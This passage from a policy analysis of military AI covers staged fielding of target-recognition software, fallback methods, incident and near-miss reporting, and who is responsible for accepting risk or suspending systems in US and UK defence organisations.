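A unit that counts the mistakes its software and reviewers make will eventually see the figures get worse. It can stop using the software and keep operating only if it has another way to do the job, and it has to prepare that alternative while the software still works.

### Introducing a tool in stages

If every battalion in a brigade starts using the tank-finding software at once, they will all discover its faults while they depend on it. Staged fielding limits this risk by starting with a trial alongside the existing method and expanding use only when the results meet a written condition.

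| Stage | How the brigade uses the software | Move forward if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background trial | It runs on live video while analysts search without seeing its alerts | Over 20 days it finds more confirmed tanks than the analysts, with no more than 30 false alarms an hour | – |
| Limited missions | One battalion uses it by day over open ground, and a second source confirms each target | Over 30 days no more than 10% of targets hit are decoys, and none is friendly or civilian | It leads to a strike on any friendly or civilian vehicle |
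| Wider use | Every battalion uses it inside its operating envelope | – | The same, or six of the 20 targets inspected in a day are decoys |

The background trial measures the analysts as well as the software. If the analysts find six tanks in ten and the software finds nine, the commander knows that suspending the software will mean missing about three more tanks in ten. Without the analysts' figure, nobody can tell whether a damaged tool is still better than none.

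The conditions treat decoys and friendly vehicles differently because hitting a friendly vehicle is rarer and far more serious. A month with 300 targets and no strikes on friendly vehicles is weak evidence of safety, and a single such strike is reason enough to move back.

Before it starts using the software, the brigade should agree on the conditions for returning it to an earlier stage, because commanders who like a tool can usually find an excuse for one day of poor performance. The software should also return to an earlier stage when its model is retrained or it is used in a new region, though perhaps only for a few days.

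Two proposals in Congress would write parts of this approach into American rules. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a May 2026 draft, would require criteria for quickly fielding a system again after a material change in its software, data or surroundings. It would cover decision-support systems that influence the use of force, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate by Kirsten Gillibrand in June, would go further by requiring a senior official to confirm in writing that fallback procedures exist before AI could support lethal targeting in operations. Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026.

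### What to prepare in advance

In an Atlantic Council report, Daniels advises American forces to expect poor communications or none. He warns that the technology is advancing faster than the training and authority people need to use it in those conditions, and he expects adversaries to exploit that gap. Evidence from exercises partly supports him. In Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026), Captain Jake Thomas, who runs information warfare for the force that plays the enemy at a US Army training centre, said his team sees over-reliance on technology "many times over". But his colleagues acknowledged that they rarely manage to cut communications completely, because some satellite radios are hard to jam and units can switch to backups. A unit should therefore practise with intermittent links as well as with none.

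US Army units already plan four ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. A brigade could plan its search for tanks in the same way. It would normally use the full model over the network, falling back first to a smaller copy stored in a vehicle, then to analysts watching video, and finally to soldiers reporting what they see by radio. An Atlantic Council report on NATO argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, only more room for human error, which is a reason to build on existing practices like this one.

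Each system also needs a safe default for when its link fails, and stopping is not always safe. The drone boats that idled off California became obstacles. A reconnaissance drone that flies straight home when jammed can lead the enemy to its crew, so it should fly to a separate landing point. A map display should keep its last picture but show the age of every symbol.

People must also be able to stop the system. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. For a drone out of radio contact, that action has to be built in before launch, for example as a timer. Closing an agent's program doesn't cancel the orders it has already given. If it has ordered 40 lorries to move, they will keep driving, so the unit needs a list of the agent's recent orders and someone with the authority to cancel them.

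A unit can fall back on manual methods only if its people practise them. *Machine Failing* quotes the US Navy's review of the USS John McCain collision, which found that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators proficient with older equipment. The opposite problem appears a few years later, when those operators have left and their replacements have only used the software. A brigade can test whether its analysts can still work manually by switching the tool off without warning during an exercise and timing how long they take to resume the search.

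A copy of the AI stored on a unit's own computers can keep working when the network or the supplier's cloud goes down. The House committee wants a Pentagon report by 31 March 2027 on AI that runs in the field without a constant connection, naming at least three commercial products suitable for trials in exercises. A unit should test its copy by disconnecting the network for a day, because software that seems independent may still need a remote login, map server or licence check. The stored copy is smaller than the cloud version, so its accuracy must be measured separately. The unit also needs a way to erase the copy before an enemy can capture it.

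### When the supplier goes

Losing a supplier differs from a technical failure because the software may work perfectly until every unit loses it at once. The supplier may go bankrupt or withdraw, or the government may ban its products, as it did with Anthropic's. When agencies must end a contract, NSPM-11 allows exceptions that can cover "operational imperatives", so a unit that can show which missions depend on a product has a better chance of keeping it for a while.

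To plan for losing its AI, a unit needs a list of the tasks that use each model, including models inside other products. Suppose a headquarters uses one language model to summarise reports, translate intercepted messages and draft supply requests. Staff can write the supply requests themselves, but they may have too few linguists to translate the messages. The headquarters should therefore arrange a second model for translation before it does so for the other tasks.

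A second model is useful only if staff know how it behaves. Each week, the headquarters could send it one in 20 messages and have a linguist compare its translations with the first model's. This costs little and reveals broken connections or prompts that no longer work. It also shows whether the models make the same mistakes. If they do, the second model protects against the loss of a supplier but not against those mistakes.

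CSIS recommends that contracts name a successor supplier and include step-in rights, which let the buyer take over a service that the supplier can no longer run. Units also need permission to repair what they have. Both chambers' versions of the American defence bill for 2027 would give the armed forces more freedom to fix their own equipment. But according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee doubted that major changes would survive negotiations over the final text.

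### A worked example: the enemy changes its decoys

NSPM-11 defines AI incident response as preparation, detection, analysis, remediation and recovery. The definition covers degraded performance and data loss or "spillage", whether a malfunction or an attack causes them. Spillage usually means secret information reaching a system not cleared for it. The memorandum's public text does not require anyone to carry out such a response.

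About 30 enemy tanks operate in the brigade's area each day. The software finds 27 of them and mistakes three decoys for tanks, and the guns have enough ammunition to engage 30 targets. Drones inspect 20 of the targets hit, and usually about two turn out to be decoys. One Monday, eight do. The enemy has put heaters inside its inflatable tanks and pressed fresh track marks into the soil behind them. Only the inspections reveal the problem, because the terrain, the brightness and the model's scores all look normal and the automatic monitor raises no alarm.

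The brigade's limit is six decoys in 20. If the true share of decoys were still 10%, chance alone would produce six or more on about one day in 90. If the share had risen to 40%, the brigade would have an 87% chance of detecting the change on the first day.

The duty officer in the operations centre suspends the software that evening. A standing order lets this officer stop it without asking anyone, but only the brigade commander can restart it, on the testers' advice. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a needless suspension makes the brigade miss some targets for a night, while a premature restart could do far more harm. Daniels lists clearer authority over AI systems throughout their life among his main recommendations, and an order like this makes authority clear for one decision.

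The software keeps running in the background so engineers can collect examples, but its alerts no longer reach the guns. The duty officer warns neighbouring brigades that use the same version and sends the division the version number, the images and the counts.

Four analysts used to check the AI's alerts from 12 drones. Without the AI, they search by eye, and each can watch two video feeds. They can cover only eight drones, so the commander leaves the four least important roads unwatched until two more trained soldiers join on Tuesday. The guns fire only when a second source, such as radar or a radio signal, supports the sighting, because a stationary decoy such as an inflatable tank can look real on video.

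The analysts find only 18 of the 30 tanks. But with 40% decoys, the software would have led the guns to 18 real tanks and 12 decoys. If the second source screens out the decoys, the brigade destroys as many tanks as it would have with the software and saves the ammunition it would have fired at the decoys. Intelligence staff also correct their count of enemy losses, since about four of Monday's ten uninspected hits were probably decoys.

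*Repair and retesting.* The supplier retrains the model on the new images and delivers it 12 days later. Testers check three things before it returns:

- New decoys. Army engineers build copies and photograph them in 100 separate settings that the supplier has not seen. If the model mistakes no more than four for tanks, testers can be over 95% confident that its error rate on such decoys is below 10%.
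- Real tanks. A model trained to reject heated decoys may start rejecting tanks with warm engines, so it must still find at least 85% of the tanks in older recordings, with those in the open and those under nets counted separately.
- The stored copy. The compressed version in the vehicles has to pass the same tests.

During recovery, the new version runs in the background for three days, and then one battalion uses it for a week, confirming every target with a second source. It returns to wider use about three and a half weeks after the suspension. The enemy may change its decoys again by then, so the inspections continue.

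### Reporting incidents and near misses

Warning neighbouring brigades may matter more than the repair, because they have the same model and will soon meet the same decoys. CSIS says operators' incident reports should prompt a decision on retraining, as should signs of drift, major changes in the operating environment and new policy. Daniels cites John Deere and Tesla as companies that have learned to use customer feedback in updates. Their vehicles can usually send data to the manufacturer, but a jammed unit has to store its logs and upload them when a link returns.

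A good system also collects near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose a fault makes the software mark friendly vehicles as hostile, and reviewers catch nine in ten of these errors. If the errors they miss cause one fatal strike a year across the army, there will also be about nine near misses a year, or one every 40 days. Even if units report only half of them, the army will learn of the fault in under three months on average, rather than after a year, when a strike has already killed someone.

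Armed forces already have systems for reporting problems with other equipment. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) consulted experts on six such systems run by the American services, in a Center for Naval Analyses study for the Pentagon. The systems cover hazards such as bird strikes, Navy cranes and faults in parachute drops.

The House draft would create a single AI programme for the whole department. It would take reports of near misses and of cases where a system caused unintended harm, left its approved limits or performed much worse in realistic conditions. An official would sort the reports by whether they needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For department-wide problems, a fix would have to be in place before operations with the system continued. That is sensible for most equipment, but during a battle the department would need to allow restricted use, for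 example only with a second source for each target.

*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, says no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. It also finds that the draft proposal protects people who report incidents less than contractors may hope, because it bars punishment only "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley expects that suppliers may become more reluctant to share unfinished models.

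### What aviation can and cannot teach

The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot who has used it explains in CircleID's *Safe for Whom* that reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, rather than to the regulator or an employer. The system protects the pilot's identity and gives limited immunity for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly, so people have a reason to admit mistakes nobody else noticed.

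A military version would lack some of these conditions, because soldiers report to commanders who also decide their promotions. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. A force could at least send reports to a safety office outside the unit's chain of command. Immunity should cover honest errors but not deliberate breaches of the law of war. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar division in a proposal for civilian AI, which would require reports of deaths and other grave events but make reports of near misses voluntary.

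Secrecy is the bigger obstacle to sharing reports of AI failures. An enemy who obtained a report that the software mistakes heated decoys for tanks would build more decoys. But if the army classifies the report too highly, the neighbouring brigade, an ally or the supplier's engineers may never read it. One remedy is to write two versions. The full report stays secret, while a short warning gives the software version and the precaution to take ("confirm stationary tanks with a second source") and leaves out the place, the unit and the error rate.

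AI errors are also harder to notice. A pilot usually knows when another aircraft has come too close, but an analyst may never learn that the software missed a tank. CSET suggests exploring automatic data collection, which would help investigators reconstruct such cases. Models change faster than aircraft, so a report without a version number may describe a fault that no longer exists.

Armed forces don't always learn well from their own aviation mishaps either. A GAO review highlighted by the Flight Safety Foundation found gaps in how the Pentagon collects, reports and analyses data on these mishaps. A new AI database could have the same gaps unless someone has the time and skill to study what it contains.

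### Which fallbacks are worth the cost?

Fallbacks take money and training time that a unit could spend on the main system. Suppose the brigade's 12 analysts each practise searching by eye for four hours a month, or 576 hours a year in total, and the software is out of use for 18 days in a year of war. On each of those days, practised analysts find 18 of the 30 tanks, and unpractised ones find 12. Practised analysts therefore find 108 more tanks over the year, at a little over five hours of practice per extra tank, which most commanders would accept. If the software were out of use for only one day a year, each extra tank would take 96 hours of practice, and the time might be better spent elsewhere.

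How often a tool will fail is hard to predict, especially when an enemy is trying to break it. It is easier to estimate how long the unit can manage without it:

| Tool | Tolerable time without it | Fallback worth buying |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for travel forms | Weeks | Written instructions |
| Summaries of routine reports | About a day | A second model, with staff reading urgent reports themselves |
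| Tank-finder | An hour or two | Practised analysts and a stored copy |
| Drone detector at a depot | Seconds | Sentries and a different type of sensor, both always on duty |

The fallback must also work despite whatever disabled the tool. A stored copy of the tank-finder helps when the network fails but not when the enemy changes its decoys, because the copy makes the same mistakes. Analysts can handle both problems, so if the brigade can afford either a stored copy or practice for its analysts, but not both, it should pay for the practice.

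Manual practice is a poor investment for tasks that people cannot do by hand. A crew facing 40 drones in two minutes will not stop them manually, however often it trains. The money would be better spent on a second automatic defence of a different design, or on nets and shelters that need no software.

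## Who in the organisation has to be responsible, and what staff do they need?

In the decoy example, a standing order named the officer who could stop the software and the commander who could restart it. Officials far from the front make other decisions about AI, and those need a responsible person just as much. When nobody is responsible for a decision, everyone involved can assume that someone else has made it. Before the strike in Minab, some of Maven's users apparently assumed that someone else had checked the old intelligence.

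### Four decisions that need an owner

For the depot's drone detector, a force could assign them like this:

| Decision | Sensible owner | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the remaining risk | The commander whose troops will live with the errors | Error rates in each condition, and the right to refuse |
| Approving fielding | A senior official outside the project | Results from independent testers |
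| Suspending the detector | The depot's duty officer | A written trigger and a fallback |
| Paying for upkeep | The head of the budget for the units that use it | The cost over its whole service life |

Project managers are a poor choice for the first two decisions, because their superiors judge them on delivering a product on time.

Upkeep is the easiest to forget. Suppose the detector costs $2 million to buy and $400,000 a year for retraining, check flights and testing. Over ten years, upkeep comes to $4 million, twice the purchase price. An office that pays only for the purchase has no reason to prefer a detector that is cheaper to maintain. The depot may also find in the second year that nobody has budgeted for retraining.

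### How Britain assigns responsibility

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, the directive published as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It keeps the ministry's existing chains of responsibility and adds one post. Each major organisation in the ministry, such as the Army, must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The duties then follow a system through its life:

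1. *Start.* The project assesses its ethical risks, including physical harm. If the risk is medium or high, the senior official who answers for the project must inform the RAISO.
2. *Approval.* The organisation itself can approve minor and moderate risks. Major ones go to a defence-wide body, and severe or critical ones to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers.
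3. *Handover.* When developers pass a system to its users, the RAISO on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it.
4. *Use.* Staff must monitor performance and take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it.
5. *Every year.* Each organisation's board must send the Second Permanent Under-Secretary a statement of assurance, backed by evidence that others can audit.

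The handover rule is especially useful because knowledge of a system's faults often stays with the people who built it. The approval rule has a weakness, because the level of approval depends on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose officials rate the depot's interceptor as a major risk by itself, but a moderate risk if a guard reviews each alarm. The Army could then approve it alone. If the guard approves almost every alarm, the risk is still major, and nobody at defence level has considered it. Officials should count a safeguard only after a trial has shown that it works.

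JSP 936 is also less specific about suspending and maintaining systems. It requires staff to withdraw a misbehaving system but does not name the post that gives the order. Heads of organisations must give the managers they appoint adequate resources, but the directive only recommends considering support throughout a system's life in contracts.

A RAISO makes sure that someone suitable is responsible for filling these gaps. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) explains that project managers handle most risks locally and that RAISOs do not test, certify or deploy systems. Seventeen organisations had a RAISO by October 2025, including the Army and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the ministry's new handbook for AI practitioners, says that suppliers need not appoint their own. The handbook sets out how concerns should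 pass from developers to the project's senior official and then to the RAISO.

It is hard to tell how well this works, because the 2025 report is the ministry's assessment of itself and gives no count of systems approved, refused or withdrawn. The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", since many supporting tools were still in development.

Oversight of AI in office work is looser. JSP 936 requires products made with AI to be labelled, but it exempts common office tools when the risk is low. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates.

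Britain has also created a faster route, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, launched in June 2026. It reports directly to the head of the armed forces and is exempt from some standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The announcement does not list the exemptions, so it is unclear whether they affect any of JSP 936's approvals. A taskforce that bypasses standard controls can still name an owner for each risk, and it has more need to because fewer people will have examined the system.

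### How the American arrangement differs

The Pentagon calls its arrangement "federated". Its AI office, the CDAO (now the Super Intelligence Office), issues guidance, and the services and agencies find their own staff to carry it out. GAO reports that one of the first steps they completed was to appoint leads for responsible AI, roughly equivalent to Britain's RAISOs.

The American guidance has less force than Britain's directive, which lists many duties that staff "must" carry out. The Pentagon's six "tenets" of responsible AI, including oversight, verification and monitoring, come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's latest review, told NPR that the department has signalled it wants the tenets followed but has not formally instructed staff to follow them (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Directive 3000.09 is binding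 but applies only to weapons.

The AI office also moved down the hierarchy in August 2025, from reporting directly to the deputy secretary of defense to reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. At a hearing that May, Representative Don Bacon said the department had plenty of senior officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

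### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO published its audit of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included systems that recognise targets, process surveillance data or support tactical decisions. GAO also checked progress on the 64 actions in the department's 2022 plan.

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
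| Projects whose requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know if anyone would continuously monitor the system in use | 3 of 10 |
| Teams that had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Planned actions still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

The uncertainty about monitoring is the most worrying answer for a planner, because a project that has not decided who will do the monitoring has probably not budgeted for it either. The six teams that identified risks may be better prepared than the other four, who may not have looked hard enough for them.

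The department had a council where its components could discuss such problems, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the division that organised it was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. Six of the ten components surveyed said that sharing tools and lessons would help them. The council still had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it should meet.

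These results do not show how common the problems are, because the ten projects were a small selection from 378 use cases. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were at an early stage, when monitoring plans may not exist yet, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. A project can also have sound tests without linking its requirements to a memo. The figures on posts and planned actions are more reliable because they are counts, not samples. However, some of the 29 unfinished actions may no longer match current policy, because the January strategy shifted the emphasis of "responsible AI" to freedom from limits set by suppliers.

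GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. But officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. GAO confirmed to NPR that the Pentagon had made neither change by 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer when NPR asked for a date.

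Hegseth reasonably complains about committees that take months or years to decide anything. But a council that does not meet also causes delay, because each service has to work out the same answer separately.

### Who counts as AI staff?

The Pentagon cannot plan its AI workforce or tell how many more specialists it needs, because it does not fully know how many it has or where they are. GAO found in December 2023 that the department had described the kinds of work involved but had not made anyone responsible for marking which posts in its personnel records involve that work. In August 2024 the department planned to mark the posts by September 2026 and finish the remaining work by March 2027, but it said it needed more money. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. In October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to make someone responsible and set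 a timeline.

A force needs to know how many testers it has to judge whether it has enough for the systems it is buying. Suppose a supplier updates the drone detector four times a year and each update takes a tester three weeks to check. That is 12 weeks of work a year, so one tester can look after about four such systems. The Pentagon would need about 95 testers if all 378 of its use cases needed the same attention, though many need much less. The Responsible AI Division's three staff are not directly comparable with that figure, because they write guidance and do not test every system.

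Projects need other staff as well as testers. The British report found that successful projects combined technical staff with specialists in data, cybersecurity, law, ethics and contracts. It divides the work of building these skills into recruiting outside experts, training some existing staff to a high level, and giving everyone else basic knowledge. In their statements, all the RAISOs identified a shortage of suitably qualified people as the biggest challenge, and the report warns that organisations without such people struggle to judge what suppliers offer.

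Ordinary users need training as well. The Pentagon claimed in June 2026 that its use of AI had grown by 1,775%, although adoption was still below 50% (Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). A large share of the workforce may therefore be about to start using AI. JSP 936 asks for training in a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual cases in which a crew has to fall back on other methods.

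NSPM-11 includes three measures to address the shortage. It directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit specialists, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence must create a curriculum on what AI can do, where it falls short and how the most advanced models are developing. The government's personnel office must set up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government, Small Wars Journal reports.

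A reserve of outside experts suits rare skills that a force needs for only a few weeks, such as investigating why a language model gave dangerous advice. Its members need security clearances in advance, because getting them would take longer than the investigation. Many leading experts also work for the laboratories that sell the models, so the force has to keep them out of decisions about their employers and rival laboratories. Outside experts can advise an official who is accepting a risk, but they cannot be responsible for the decision, because they will have left by the time the system fails.

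### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth's largest organisational change is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September 2026. A four-star officer would lead it and bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Project Agincourt, the team that is also trying out his new buying method, is preparing it. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a one-page memorandum issued on 30 November and reported in December that it set these dates:

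| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on powers to buy equipment and act in some ways like a military service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The first task may help the workforce most. If robotics becomes a recognised career, the services can count their specialists and promote them without moving them to unrelated jobs.

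Such a command needs authority from Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already backed a similar four-star command in its draft defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*), but support for it in the final bill is uncertain (Defense Daily, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). Under the memorandum, Hegseth would delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Delegation might let the work begin, but a later secretary could easily reverse it.

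Funding for the new command is also in doubt. The start-up money is meant to come from a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate by a simple majority. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the bill might not pass. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, has since ruled out the $350 billion that the administration wanted for defence, but thought a version with around $100 billion had better prospects, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. Newsinfo, a Russian news site, puts the sum connected with the new command at $54.6 billion, more than half of the smaller bill.

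It is not yet clear who would make which decisions. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component command. Newsinfo adds that the services keep their large aircraft programmes for now and will retain key roles in running programmes and keeping forces ready. If a software fault appears in a Navy drone boat, the Navy's programme manager, the component commander and the new four-star commander could each have a claim to decide whether to suspend the fleet. The implementation guidance should settle who makes such decisions before the command takes over any equipment.

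### A central body or experts in every service?

Newsinfo reports that Mark Cancian of CSIS doubts one command can suit all drones, because they include both a $500 quadcopter and a $150 million Triton reconnaissance aircraft. He also expects friction because the services use drones for different tasks.

The best argument for centralising is that experts are scarce and demand for them is uneven. Suppose ten services and agencies each have one test team, a test takes a month on average, and each team is busy 80% of the time. If requests arrive at random and tests vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of four months. If the ten teams form a single pool and take the next request from any service, the average wait falls to about six days, because no team sits idle while a project elsewhere waits.

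The calculation assumes that any team can test any system, but a specialist in ships' radar would need weeks to learn how tanks hide. Experts who work beside a unit also hear about faults sooner and know which ones matter. A central office can also spread mistakes if it approves one flawed model for every service.

A central body is better than the services at writing standard contract terms, running shared simulators, collecting incident reports and lending out rare specialists. The services should write their own requirements, train their own crews and decide when to suspend a system. The commander who will use a weapon should remain responsible for the risk of using it, because people in a distant office would not suffer the consequences of an error or of going without the weapon.

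Independent testing needs separate protection because a command that buys drones, wants them quickly and also fights with them has several reasons to accept a doubtful result. Its test results should go to someone outside the command, although the cut to the Pentagon's operational test office makes that harder.

NATO bodies can develop standards and offer guidance on AI without having power over national forces. The alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in late 2024. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), from a multinational centre that supports NATO, explains to commanders how AI works, where it helps and what risks it brings. Neither the board nor the centre can accept a risk on behalf of a national commander. Under JSP 936, a RAISO must be satisfied that AI from another country meets British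 policy before British forces use it. A NATO certificate would make that easier if it listed the software version and the conditions tested, but an ally might keep those details secret.

### The data and computing a force must own

At a minimum, a force needs to own the labelled recordings, test cases and logs that retraining, testing and investigations depend on. Storage is rarely an obstacle. If a brigade's 12 drones each recorded eight hours of video a day at five megabits a second, a year of footage would take up about 80 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large disks. Labelling 2,000 images a month at 30 seconds each would take about 17 hours. A brigade has the capacity for this work, but will do it only if someone is assigned to save and label the footage.

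Allies can supply data that a force at peace cannot collect. In August 2026 Britain became the first international partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data, according to Cole and Wilkinson. British forces will still need their own recordings, because a model trained on images from one camera may perform worse with another. JSP 936 gives a match between the sensors used in training and in operation as an example of what makes training data accurate.

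Computing is more expensive, especially for secret work. Under JSP 936, a model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. If a headquarters trains a commercial model further on secret reports, it can no longer run the resulting model on an ordinary commercial cloud. It needs secure computers with enough capacity for daily use, retraining and tests. Otherwise, the tests will have to wait whenever operations are busy.

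Few forces could afford to build a frontier model, and they do not need to own one for every task. They should be able to run and retrain the small models that weapons and sensors depend on. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, which CSIS says funds computing and research to reduce reliance on foreign providers, may help with this. For larger models, forces can rent access from more than one supplier and reserve secure capacity for the most important tasks. Cole and Wilkinson expect Britain to keep relying on American technology, and report that some policymakers fear a foreign "kill switch". JSP 936 asks officials to check whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms or models would stop them from maintaining, changing or operating a system. They need to check before buying, while they can still choose another supplier.
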